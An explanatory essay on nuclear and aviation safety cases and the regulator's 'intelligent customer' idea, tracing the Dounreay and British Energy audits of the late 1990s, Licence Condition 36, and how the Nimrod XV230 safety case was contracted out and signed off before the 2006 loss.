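# The intelligent customer: what is lost when an organisation contracts out its safety case

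## Safety cases and the meaning of "intelligent customer"

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear sites in Britain must have one by law, and the Ministry of Defence had one for its Nimrod aircraft, one of which it lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people aboard. A safety case for a large plant runs to many documents and requires specialists, so organisations often pay somebody else to write it. Britain's nuclear regulator allows this only if the buyer is an "intelligent customer", meaning roughly that it knows enough to see when work is needed, ask for the right thing and judge what it gets.

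### What a safety case contains and who uses it

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Britain. *Safety cases*, the guide its inspectors have used since June 2026, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. ONR expects a reader to be able to trace claims through arguments to evidence.

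A claim is an assertion that someone can check. ONR's example is that nuclear fuel "maintains its integrity as a barrier to fission product release", meaning that the fuel keeps its radioactive contents in during normal running and the faults that the designers anticipate. An argument is the reasoning that ties the claim to facts. Here it might be that the metal casing around the fuel never gets hot enough to split. The evidence is the facts, such as calculations, test results, records of how the plant has behaved and reports that validate the computer codes. ONR also expects the safety case to state its assumptions, which are the source of many problems.

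Alongside the argument, engineers keep a hazard log, a running register of the hazards identified in the system. It records each hazard's causes, potential severity and controls, and any unfinished work on it. The log can hide a weak argument. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose list of safety case "traps" ONR reprints in its guide, described cases that declare every identified hazard acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to the hazard log for proof, when the real position is less clear-cut.

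A safety case is usually a set of documents. A summary report describes the main hazards, the measures against them and the remaining risk, supported by analyses, test data and training records. The safety case must also provide instructions for the people on the plant: limits on how they may run it (which ONR calls operating rules), maintenance schedules, training requirements and emergency plans.

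Those instructions explain ONR's list of readers: operators and maintainers, managers who make decisions based on the case, and engineers who keep it up to date. Regulators read safety cases too, but ONR (2026), consulting on new assessment principles in July, described them as "primarily intended for operators, not regulators". In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR announced that it wants to help companies return their safety cases to "their original purpose" as working documents, which suggests that a fair number have become paperwork for the regulator.

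### A claim about a tank

In an invented example, a site stores liquid in an upright tank that holds 1,000 cubic metres. The safety case claims that the tank will not overflow during filling. The argument is that an alarm sounds at 900 cubic metres and an operator then has time to shut the inlet valve. The evidence is a calculation and some drill records. The pump delivers 100 cubic metres an hour, so the remaining space takes an hour to fill, and in drills an operator reached the valve within 20 minutes. An engineer who checked the arithmetic and the records would find nothing wrong.

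Suppose the site has started running three pumps at once when deliveries bunch up. Liquid then arrives at 300 cubic metres an hour, and the time available falls from an hour to 20 minutes, which leaves no margin.

Or suppose the gauge works by measuring pressure at the bottom of the tank, the manufacturer calibrated it for water, and the site has switched to a liquid that is a fifth less dense. The gauge now shows 80 per cent of the true volume. It reads 800 when the tank is full, so the alarm at 900 never sounds.

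The case is still correct about the tank its author had in mind, but the pumps and the liquid depend on how the tank is used, and the people who know that work on the site. A consultant working from drawings may never learn of these details unless someone there mentions them. ONR's list of typical symptoms of a bad safety case includes a document that doesn't match the real facility because operators had no say in it or its authors did not know the place.

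A careful author can guard against some of this by turning the assumptions into operating rules, such as running only one pump at a time and handling nothing lighter than water. These rules help only while the crew knows them and someone in charge remembers why they exist. In a busy week, a manager who has never seen the calculation behind the one-pump rule sees it as pointless caution.

### Why the operator has to make the case

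UK law makes the operator of a nuclear installation responsible for its safety case. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR, and a standard condition of that licence requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case. (ONR often writes "dutyholder", a wider term for whoever the law makes responsible, which on a licensed site is the licensee.) The first principle in the draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) places prime responsibility for safety on whoever is responsible for the activity that creates the radiation risk, and ONR adds that a licensee cannot delegate this responsibility. Designers, manufacturers and contractors have duties of their own, but these do not replace the licensee's.

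There are practical reasons for this arrangement. Detailed codes of practice work well where many plants do similar jobs with similar hazards. Nuclear sites vary a great deal, and ONR tells the inspectors who check safety documentation that most licence conditions set a goal and leave the specifics to the dutyholder. Somebody then has to argue from the details of the site that it meets the goal, and the operator has those details. The operator can also act on what it finds, by fitting a second alarm or banning the third pump, while a consultant can only recommend these things.

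The law also requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", so a safety case has to cover what more could be done at the site. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, wanted rules of this kind to make people think "as actively as they can" about how to reduce risks. On that view, the people who think through a safety case get part of its benefit from doing so.

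### The five abilities

Operators of hazardous plant buy in a lot of expertise. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors, sets out seven principles on the use of contractors and names decisions about contractors as a direct contributor to several accidents, including the 2005 explosion and fire at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. ONR's remedy is the intelligent customer, which it defines as an organisation's capability "to understand where and when work is needed", to specify that work, to set suitable standards, to supervise, and to "review, evaluate and accept" the result.

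Seeing the need is the first of the five and probably the hardest to buy. Somebody at the tank site has to realise that a lighter liquid means the risk of overflow must be reassessed. There may be no consultant under contract then, so if the site's own staff miss it, nobody will ask for the reassessment.

Specifying the work means telling the consultant what to analyse, such as three pumps and every liquid the tank might hold in the next few years. A site that asks for "an overflow assessment of the tank" is likely to get one for the tank as shown on the drawings. Setting standards means deciding how good the answer has to be, for instance how reliable an alarm must be before the site relies on it, or how much spare time is enough. If the customer has no view, the contractor will apply its own standard, which may be a good one, but the customer will not be able to explain why.

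Supervision happens while the work is going on. ONR says that when contractors prepare a safety case, the licensee must be able to make sure that the contractors are suitably qualified, follow an appropriate method and use the correct data and assumptions. At the tank site, this could be as simple as someone asking the analyst in the second week what density he has used.

Last, the customer has to judge the finished work and accept it. ONR expects the licensee to understand the limitations of the analysis, to question and challenge it, and to be able to lead the presentation of the safety case arguments to the regulator. Leading the presentation is a good practical test, because a manager who has read only the summary will struggle to answer questions.

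ONR prints its own definition beside a shorter one from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. The IAEA defines an intelligent customer as an organisation or individual with the competence "to specify the scope and standard of a required product or service" and afterwards to assess whether the supply meets the specified requirements. This definition leaves out recognising the need for the work and supervising it. It also sets a narrower test, because a customer that checks the work only against its own specification will miss errors in that specification. If it wrongly specified that a tank was full of water, it would accept a flawless analysis based on that mistake.

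The two bodies largely agree despite this difference. The IAEA's requirements on management for safety, which ONR quotes in an appendix, say that the buyer must assess the supply against the "applicable safety requirements", a test that the tank full of water would fail. *The “Intelligent Customer”*, an article on the Human Factors 101 website, reproduces a longer IAEA definition in which management understands the need for the contractor, supervises the work and reviews it "before, during and after implementation". Like ONR, the longer definition treats the intelligent customer as an attribute of the organisation and not of particular post holders. The words "or individual" in the short definition fit poorly with that view.

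ONR may soon shorten its definition of "intelligent customer". In its draft, the term covers only recognising the need and specifying the work, while oversight and acceptance move to a list of supply chain arrangements just below. Licensees would still have to do all four. ONR aims to publish the final text in December 2026, according to its *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026), and the five-part definition stands until then.

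### Writing, understanding and answering for a case

"Owning" a safety case can mean writing it, understanding it or answering for it. Writing it means doing the analysis and drafting. Understanding it means knowing what its claims rest on, where the argument is weak and which limits the plant must operate within. Answering for it means being legally responsible if the argument turns out to be wrong.

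An organisation can have almost anyone competent write its safety case. ONR treats cases prepared by contractors as an ordinary arrangement, and its 2026 guide also provides for text or analysis generated by artificial intelligence, as long as the case discloses it and the dutyholder applies appropriate oversight. The licensee remains legally responsible for having an adequate case, even if it hires a consultancy to write it or names one of its managers the "safety case owner".

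Neither a contract nor a statute can settle who understands a safety case, because understanding depends on particular people, who may retire, change jobs or never have learned the case in the first place. ONR tells its inspectors that ownership requires an understanding of the case and its assumptions, the technical capability to act on work that others have produced, and the involvement of users in preparing the case. Even so, a company can be fully answerable for a safety case that none of its employees understands, and its paperwork may look much like any other company's.

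People disagree about how much of the writing an organisation can hand over before it loses its understanding of the safety case. ONR expects the licensee to be able to make an informed challenge, but not to know enough to carry out the detailed analysis itself. Human Factors 101, which quotes that passage from an earlier edition of ONR's guide, also sets a much harder test. It asks, "Could you do the work yourself if the contractor was to disappear?" and then asks when the organisation last did so. Plenty of sites could meet ONR's standard but be unable to do the work themselves.

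The argument for ONR's position is that some analyses come up only once in many years, so no single site could keep a specialist in each of them busy or in practice. The argument for the harder test is that someone who has never done a given kind of analysis is badly placed to notice a gap in one. Human Factors 101 holds that an organisation must know what its safety case leaves out and what ought to be there. In the tank example, every line of the calculation was right, and the fault was a missing sentence about density. But an analyst with no knowledge of the site would have missed it too, which suggests that a company needs both skill in analysis and knowledge of the plant, and can lose either.

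One way to keep them together is to have the users help write the document. *When a nuclear power station becomes a demolition site* (Nichol, 2026) describes how the team at Calder Hall, a retired nuclear station at Sellafield, wrote a new "risk case" with the safety specialists and plant staff who would use it. This is the project's own account, and the remaining nuclear risk there is small, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work at a plant where the analysis is difficult.

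## The 1990s: nuclear sites that came to depend on contractors

Much of what ONR now expects of an intelligent customer took shape in the late 1990s, when inspectors examined two nuclear operators that had cut their own staff and relied on contractors. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), a public body, ran the Dounreay research site on the north coast of Scotland. British Energy, which the government had privatised in 1996, owned the country's newer nuclear power stations. The inspectors came from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) that then did ONR's job.

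### A severed cable at Dounreay

Dounreay opened in 1954 and became Britain's centre for fast-breeder reactors, which make new fuel as they run. It stopped producing power in 1994, which left UKAEA with three reactors to dismantle and a Fuel Cycle Area, the part of the site that reprocessed nuclear material. Over the next four years UKAEA reorganised the site, lost experienced staff and moved work, including some senior posts, to contractors, a shift known as contractorisation.

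In November 1996 an MP asked the government how many staff had left Dounreay, which contractors were on the site and what each was doing. According to Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament, the minister replied that these were operational matters for UKAEA. He also said that HSE had served two improvement notices (legal orders to put something right) on Dounreay in 1995 and two more the previous month.

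In May 1998 an excavation contractor's digger cut through the main power cable, and the emergency supply failed to take over. The Fuel Cycle Area lost power for 16 hours, according to The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*, though the trade magazine Business Insurance said 12. Managers waited an hour before declaring an emergency.

HSE and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) responded by auditing how UKAEA managed safety. The audit's terms of reference, in Hansard (1998), listed "the effects of contractorisation" first, ahead of reprocessing, radioactive waste, decommissioning, the handling of incidents and the site's dealings with UKAEA's corporate management. So the regulators already suspected that contractorisation was a problem before the audit began.

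UKAEA apparently suspected it too. Arthur (1998), in *Dounreay officials order shake-up of key safety jobs*, reported that the site director, Roy Nelson, had written to all 1,400 staff to announce changes to more than 60 key jobs. UKAEA would move 20 managers from contractors onto its own payroll, hire 40 more people in engineering and add six radiation protection advisers. It would take back the senior posts after 2001, when its contract with the consultants WS Atkins ran out. UKAEA itself employed only 817 people at Dounreay that year, so nearly 600 of those who got the letter presumably worked for other employers.

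### The audit of 1998

The team consisted of HSE inspectors from several disciplines and one from SEPA. They began on 1 June, spent 19 days investigating and published a report with 143 recommendations in September. They found no immediate danger, and the chief inspector, Laurence Williams, called the site "currently safe", but he also spoke of "many chronic safety problems".

The auditors' main finding was that four years of changes had "so weakened the management and technical base at Dounreay" that UKAEA was badly placed to decommission the site, which was by then its main job there (quoted in The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay*). Experienced people had left, responsibilities for health and safety had become unclear, and UKAEA depended too much on contractors for key functions. Managers judged themselves by their own standards, some of which the rest of the industry would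 have rejected. Staff told the auditors that senior managers rarely walked around the plant.

NII later listed the Dounreay report among its texts on the intelligent customer. The auditors wrote that "control of activities had been delegated too far" in many cases, so that UKAEA was not in control, and that UKAEA was not "in a position to understand the safety significance of the contractors' activities". Lack of control and lack of understanding are separate failures, since a manager may have full authority to stop a digger and still not know what the cable in its path supplies. An organisation can recover control by changing a contract or a reporting line, but understanding takes longer to recover. The auditors also suspected that UKAEA had been running plants in the Fuel Cycle Area without clear knowledge of some of the risks, which would have made it hard to judge anyone's work there.

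HSE did not object to UKAEA using contractors, provided that UKAEA regained effective control of everything on the site. UKAEA published its action plan on 30 November 1998. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that UKAEA accepted the need for a "culture change" but stressed that the auditors had found the site safe. Donald Dewar, the Secretary of State for Scotland, called the plan "an encouraging first step on what will be a long journey" in a written answer in Hansard (1998).

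Two years after the audit, the regulators had closed nine of the 143 recommendations, and another 20 were in a six-month review, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By 2001 they had closed 89. Of the other 54, half needed several more years and half were strategic matters, some with timescales of decades. The regulators closed the last of them by April 2008, when the site passed to a new licensee, though their summary in *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site* describes only "most" of the work as complete.

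UKAEA continued to use contractors on a large scale. Its statement on the 2001 report, *Dounreay Praised For Implementing Nearly 143 Recommendations For Improvement*, put its workforce at 1,158, up by 341 since 1998, with about 1,000 contractors on the site at any one time. Annual spending had risen from under £100 million to £140–150 million, of which about £80 million still went on contracts. UKAEA had added employees of its own who could direct the contractors, and it needed much more money to do so.

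### British Energy's two licensees

British Energy ran six stations in England through one subsidiary and two in Scotland through another, and each subsidiary was a licensee. Both had cut staff in the run-up to privatisation and began further cuts soon afterwards, under the names "Vision 2000" in England and "Route 21" in Scotland. NII inspected their procedures for managing the cuts in 1997 and early 1998 and found them generally acceptable.

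Then British Energy proposed to merge the two technical teams from 1 January 1999 while keeping two separate licences, because a single licence had become commercially unattractive. NII let the boards merge but withheld its agreement to any change that mattered to safety until it had carried out an audit. It also had reason to audit because recent safety reviews had been of doubtful quality, promised modifications were late and some of the technical advice was poor. NII had taken up these problems one by one, but they were frequent enough to suggest a common cause.

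Eleven inspectors formed the core of the team, which included people who had worked on the Dounreay audit. In March and April 1999 they visited the licensees' technical centres in Gloucester and East Kilbride, and in May they went to some of the main contractors, so that they could see the relationship from both ends. They interviewed more than 250 people in confidence and checked what they heard against the licensees' documents. The earlier inspections had looked at the procedure for cutting posts. This time the team looked at what was left afterwards. (NIRS (2000), an American group that campaigns against nuclear power, later filed the published report with the US regulator, to oppose a company half-owned by British Energy that wanted to take over the Oyster Creek reactor.)

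The English licensee had planned on "doing less, with less". It cut staff, but the work did not shrink, so it hired contractors to fill the gaps, including some of the people it had just paid to leave. In some key safety areas, the remaining employees had to supervise the contractors on top of their own jobs. Many worked long hours that they did not record, so the company could not tell how short-staffed it was.

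The company's procedure should have prevented this. Managers had to meet certain preconditions before anyone left. The auditors found that managers had weakened some of these into open-ended promises, so that "provide a trained replacement before release" became "provide training". Managers sometimes signed the form after the person had gone. Nobody had worked out the minimum set of skills the company needed to keep, so there was no set limit to the cuts. In several specialities the company had only one expert left. This had also been true of graphite, the material of the reactor cores, until managers decided to spread the knowledge to others.

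The Scottish licensee was more orderly. It kept people in post until the planned work had actually fallen, and the auditors praised its register of who was qualified to do what. But in some technical areas the register listed only contractors, and in at least one it listed nobody. Directors had told the auditors that they would make sure no contractor knew more about an area than the licensees did. It is hard to see how they could have kept that promise in the areas where the register listed only contractors.

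Neither company had a formal policy on when to use contractors. In the English company, the auditors found only one manager who had anything formally written down about the intelligent customer role. But staff at all levels of British Energy seemed committed to safety, the auditors found no sign that anyone was suppressing safety problems, and some groups thought the cuts had improved their work. The civil engineers checked contractors' designs so thoroughly that the auditors likened it to a second verification. The auditors judged that the problems mattered over the medium to long term and did not threaten the immediate safety of the stations.

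The auditors made 103 recommendations. They told both licensees to stop cutting staff until they could show that their forecasts of work were reliable, to define and pay for the skills they had to keep, and to write policies on why, when and how they used contractors. Both also had to plan for a key contractor going out of business or changing hands. The English company was told to reverse its growing use of contractors for structural assessment and to recover its own expertise in radiation chemistry. The Scottish company was told to "recover its full in house intelligent customer capability", which implies that it had lost some of it. The licensees accepted the principal findings.

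Under the proposed merger, an engineer employed by the English company might advise a Scottish station. The Scottish company would then in effect be taking outside advice, even though both companies belonged to British Energy. The auditors wanted to know who in the Scottish company would review that advice. They thought each licensee needed its own intelligent customer capability.

### The harder test in the 1999 appendix

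An appendix to the audit sets out what the inspectors had been looking for. It is the source of the harder test that Human Factors 101 still uses, about managing without the contractor. NII, the regulator, called this test the simplest way to recognise an intelligent customer.

The inspectors argued that records can hold information, but only experienced people can apply it to a new situation, and those people lose key detail without "hands on" practice. These people should therefore do research, help to write standards, and do the original thinking about the site's particular hazards. They also have to "know what they don't know" and judge how much the gap matters to the decision they are making.

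Supervising contractors leaves engineers less time for engineering. A company that contracts out more work may therefore need more specialists of its own than its remaining workload suggests, but the English licensee had assumed the opposite.

The appendix is less strict than its best-known question suggests. It allows for work that the in-house team cannot do themselves, as long as they can specify, lead, review and accept it. That is close to ONR's present position, although the emphasis on when somebody last did the work has since faded.

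### What two audits can show about cause

Neither audit showed that relying on contractors had caused an accident. A contractor's digger cut the cable at Dounreay, but an employee could have done the same, and the incident was serious because of the back-up supply's failure and the hour's delay. Some of the site's problems were also older than the reorganisation. UKAEA had done almost nothing for ten years about a reactor that had shut in 1977. Dewar told Parliament that an earlier inspection had raised concerns about the Fuel Cycle Area and led to a programme of improvements (Hansard, 1998).

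At both organisations, experienced people left, contractors arrived and responsibilities moved at the same time, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. It is fairly clear that British Energy, at least in England, cut staff first and then used contractors to cover the shortage, so its dependence on them was partly a result of the cuts. Supervising the contractors then made the shortage worse. Dounreay's recovery does not help to separate the effects, because UKAEA got more staff and much more money at the same time.

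Dounreay was publicly owned, so privatisation does not explain its dependence on contractors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Williams later told a committee of MPs that outsourcing and staff cuts looked much the same in the public and private parts of the industry. He said the pressure to outsource and cut staff was economic.

NII chose to audit two operators it was already worried about, and it had no comparison site that had contracted out as much work and stayed in control of it. The two audits are also not fully independent of each other, because the same inspectorate carried out both, with some of the same people and the same idea of what a licensee should be.

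The audits are much better evidence of how an organisation loses capability. The auditors saw the softened preconditions and the register with no employees on it for themselves, and these show steps by which a competent company can lose its specialists without anyone deciding that it should. It remained unclear whether that loss had led to incidents, and the auditors asked the Scottish licensee to review incidents during the cuts and establish whether loss of "corporate memory" had played a part. An obvious candidate for review was the incident at Hunterston B, one of the licensee's stations, in December 1998, when storms cut the grid connection twice and a back-up diesel generator developed a fault. HSE's investigators blamed a mixture of procedures, a plant fault and "operational weaknesses", a term too vague to show whether lost expertise had contributed.

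### Licence Condition 36

In August 1998 HSE still saw no need for a new rule. In *The United Kingdom's National Report* (1998), it told the other countries in the Convention on Nuclear Safety that the use of contractors "has not so far caused major difficulties to licence compliance" and that its powers over staff cuts were sufficient. The report covered only power stations and so excluded Dounreay, but the audit team had already finished its 19 days there. When HSE updated the report three years later, it added "at nuclear power stations" to the sentence about contractors.

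Since about the time of privatisation, HSE had controlled reorganisations through voluntary agreements and through licence conditions written for quality assurance and changes to plant. In 1999 it concluded that it needed a condition specifically about organisation and resources. HSE explained in *The United Kingdom's National Report* (2001) that licensees had shown signs of growing resistance where its involvement might delay their commercial plans, and that reorganisations were getting faster and larger. It attached Licence Condition 36 to every nuclear site licence at the end of July 1999 and gave licensees until April 2000 to make their arrangements. The British Energy team had finished its visits that May, so its impressions may have influenced the decision, but its findings were published only in January 2000.

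The first version of the condition dealt with organisational change. Before reorganising or cutting posts, a licensee had to consider the effect on safety. HSE could demand a safety case for a change that might matter to safety, and could stop the change until it was satisfied. Licensees had to grade each change by the harm it could do if they planned or executed it badly, so a company could not earn a lower grade by promising to do the job well.

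HSE also expected each licensee to draw up a baseline, a record that justified the size, structure and experience of its organisation. The licensee could not assume that its existing structure was adequate. This directly addressed the problem at British Energy, where managers had been cutting staff towards a minimum that nobody had defined. HSE declined to set that minimum itself, reasoning that in a goal-setting system the licensee has to justify the number.

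A rule about change doesn't address a licensee that is already short of people and changes nothing. The baseline covered part of this gap. By June 2012, when ONR finished assessing NNB GenCo, the company preparing to build the Hinkley Point C power station, the condition also required a licensee to provide and maintain adequate money and staff, according to ONR's *LC36 organisational capability*. That duty now comes before the control of change in the condition, which is titled "Organisational capability". In November 2024 ONR's inspectors returned to Dounreay to check a reorganisation under Condition 36, according to ONR's *Dounreay inspection ID 53382* (2024).

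## 2001 to 2005: how the Nimrod safety case was contracted out and signed off

The Ministry of Defence and the aircraft maker BAE Systems began work in 2001 on a safety case for the Nimrod, the RAF's maritime reconnaissance aircraft, and finished it in 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the faults that destroyed the aircraft, and that careful work on it would have prevented the loss.

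### A hot pipe and a dry bay

The Nimrod was derived from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave traces the danger to three design decisions. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from the engines and helped start them. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a supplementary air-conditioning system that took its air from the duct. Ten years later British Aerospace made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature. The Polish defence publication Altair notes that both companies later became part of BAE Systems.

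The duct ran through the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment in the lower fuselage. A dry bay is a space beside a fuel tank that should stay free of fuel. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the pipes there were at 400 degrees, hot enough to ignite fuel without a spark. The air-conditioning system kept the duct in routine use throughout a flight.

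Fuel could get into the dry bay during air-to-air refuelling. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, a Military Aviation Authority manual on safety cases, a valve on a tank just forward of the bay could release fuel when the tank overflowed. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in again through joints and seals. Couplings between fuel pipes could also leak inside the bay.

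Each of the three changes had a sensible purpose, and an engineer who looked at any one alone might have approved it. A safety case for the whole aircraft should have shown that the danger came from their combination. The crew could do nothing about a fire in the dry bay because they had no access to it and it had no fire protection, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

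### What the Ministry ordered

Regulations that came into force in September 2002 made a safety case compulsory for military aircraft. Its purpose was to identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod safety case had started the year before.

The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), which the Ministry produced for another of its aircraft, lists the main documents that governed safety cases. They included Business Procedure 1201 on managing the safety of equipment, the Ministry's airworthiness regulations and Defence Standard 00-56. So the people responsible for the Nimrod already had a method to follow.

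The Nimrod Integrated Project Team (IPT), the Ministry team that managed the aircraft, gave the first two phases of the safety case to BAE Systems and later carried out a third. The programme cost about £400,000, according to Altair, and BAE Systems did most of the analysis. BAE Systems was a natural choice because it had inherited the original makers' design work, but this also meant it was being asked to look for faults in its predecessors' decisions.

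The IPT used a second company, QinetiQ, as its independent adviser. QinetiQ had been part of the Ministry's own research agency, DERA, until 2001, and the Tornado report's references list the first issue of a safety document under DERA's name and the second under QinetiQ's. The Ministry was therefore buying some of the expertise that it might once have used in-house to check a contractor's work.

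The Ministry was also short of money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's chapter on the Ministry, records a 3 per cent budget cut over 2000 to 2003 and an assumed efficiency saving of 3 per cent a year. The organisation that supported equipment in service was trying to cut its costs by a fifth in five years. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had warned that shrinking resources conflicted with growing demands, and had called for management "closely attuned to the incipient threat to safe standards".

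The IPT put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case project and did not supervise that person adequately. It also failed to follow its own Safety Management Plan. At this stage, even without special insight into hot air ducts, a competent customer could have required BAE Systems to work with aircrew and maintainers from the start, and could have defined "complete" to mean that every catastrophic hazard had been assessed.

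### Phases 1 and 2: BAE Systems' analysis

Analysts grade the risk of each hazard in a hazard log by combining how bad the outcome would be with how likely it is. Fire from the hot duct was hazard 73 (H73) in the Nimrod log.

*MASSC Issue 3* describes several errors in the safety case's treatment of this hazard, including a claim that the part of the aircraft where the fire later started had a fire detection and suppression system, when it had neither. Haddon-Cave's criticism in 2017 was milder: that the case had not dealt with the absence of fire suppression. The error described in the manual is more serious, because a reader who believes that a system will put out a fire has less reason to worry about how one might start.

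According to the safety case, the duct was in use only while the engines were starting. Anyone who regularly operated the air conditioning in flight could have corrected that. The case also relied on insulation to keep the surface of the hot pipes cooler than the air inside. But the insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some sections of pipe. A maintainer could have found much of this by inspecting the pipes with a torch.

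These errors resemble those at the invented tank. The BAE Systems analysts had design records, while the RAF had the aircraft. The manual lists the errors without assigning each to a phase, but most probably date from the contractor's analysis, which the Review's summary describes as "riddled with errors of fact, analysis and risk categorisation".

The IPT could have combined the two kinds of knowledge. In the Review, Haddon-Cave criticised it for failing to ensure "adequate operator involvement" in the first two phases. In his speech eight years later he went further, saying that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base in Scotland, had been involved and that very few people there knew the case existed. On either account, the IPT accepted a description of the aircraft without properly checking it with the people who flew and repaired it.

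BAE Systems also left much of the work unfinished. It had marked 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning that somebody still had work to do on them, and 30 per cent "Unclassified", meaning that they had no risk grade. Some hazards, including H73, were in both groups.

Hazard logs exist partly to track unresolved hazards, so an open entry is not necessarily a sign of bad work. Under the Ministry of Defence's current procedure, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, teams agree their risk categories and define their status labels when they set up the log. But an open, ungraded hazard cannot support a claim that the aircraft is safe. For H73, the contractor had reached no conclusion that the Ministry could accept or reject.

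In 2009 BAE Systems acknowledged "a number of failings" in how it had applied its own procedures between 2001 and 2004, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*). This admission was narrower than Haddon-Cave's findings, which included deliberate concealment by the company when it handed over the work.

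### The 2004 handover

BAE Systems presented its work to the IPT and QinetiQ at meetings in 2004, giving them the impression that it had completed the task properly and they could sign it off. According to the Review's summary, it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified, many of them with only a vague recommendation for "further work".

In his speech, Haddon-Cave described a "PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon" at which the customer signed off the supposedly complete case. A slide presentation suits a contractor who wants to avoid a subject, because the contractor chooses the slides and the audience has to know what is missing to ask about it.

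The concealment does not fully excuse the customer, because the IPT had BAE Systems' reports and failed to read them carefully or check the work in any other way. Even someone who did not know how a Nimrod worked could have counted the hazards marked "Open" or "Unclassified" before the meeting and asked why so many remained.

A reader with some engineering knowledge would also have ranked the unfinished hazards by how much damage they could do, and put a possible fire involving fuel and a very hot pipe near the top. That reader would then have asked what the "further work" consisted of, who would do it and whether the RAF should keep using the duct in the meantime. If BAE Systems had no answer, the IPT had a good reason to refuse to sign.

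By comparison, the table of contents of the Tornado report, from the same year, lists an annex headed "Summary of ongoing developmental areas". Anyone who opened the report could see that some work was still going on and where to read about it. The annex may have been incomplete, and including it did not make the Tornado analysis better.

As independent adviser, QinetiQ should have reviewed BAE Systems' work, but it never clarified what its role involved, and it sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. It did not check whether BAE Systems had graded risks appropriately or included evidence for the protections it claimed. It then signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports.

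The IPT had also failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor, who would have audited the case. The contractor had described its own work to two organisations, neither of which had read it properly, though QinetiQ's presence at the meetings may have made it look as if the Ministry had an outside check.

ONR expects a licensee to be able to lead the presentation of its own safety case. The Nimrod IPT fell well short of that standard at the handover, where it listened while the contractor led. The IPT may have lacked the expertise to judge a difficult analysis of fire in an ageing aircraft, but it had already failed at tasks that did not require that expertise.

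Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this thought they were documenting what they already knew, so they saw an open hazard as incomplete paperwork. The 30 years of flying were evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seemed, because the aircraft had carried permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment for only about half that time and the RAF had begun to use the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s.

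### The third phase: H73 becomes "Tolerable"

In the third phase of the safety case, after the handover, the Ministry's own team, the IPT, graded the unfinished hazards itself. One of these was H73, which the contractor had not graded and the IPT classed as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the basis for the team's grading "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

George Baber, the IPT's leader, told the inquest into the deaths that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action, according to Army Technology. An explosion in flight is about as bad an outcome as a hazard log can contain, so the risk could look tolerable only if the team thought it very unlikely.

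It is less clear when H73 was graded. A BBC report of Baber's evidence, copied into the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, places the grading at a meeting in August 2004 and describes the analysis as joint work with BAE Systems. Haddon-Cave says the contractor left H73 open and ungraded, and the IPT graded it after the handover. His sequence is safer to follow because he had examined the production of the case in detail and thought the inquest had produced little evidence of value.

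The IPT could have checked the likelihood the safety case gave for fuel leaks. The safety case rated leaks from fuel pipes as improbable, citing data from aircraft in service, and put the chance of a leak from a coupling at once in a million flying hours. Yet *MASSC Issue 3*, drawing on the full Review, gives 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988. By 2006 the aircraft on operations were having one a fortnight.

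At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks would take 30 million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the RAF would have needed more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously to have that many leaks in a year. Perhaps the analysts meant the rate to apply to each coupling separately. Even then, if each aircraft had a hundred couplings, the RAF would have needed about 34 Nimrods flying continuously.

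Most leaks do not cause a fire, because the fuel has to escape where it can reach a surface hot enough to ignite it. An explosion is therefore less likely than a leak, but the team could not sensibly estimate the chance of an explosion from such a bad estimate of the chance of a leak. A maintenance engineer who had spent a winter fixing couplings would have known from that work alone that the leak estimate was wrong.

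In November 2004 the hot air duct that supplied the air-conditioning system burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The IPT and BAE Systems did not complete the safety case until 2005, so they had time to take H73 out of the "Tolerable" category and look at it again.

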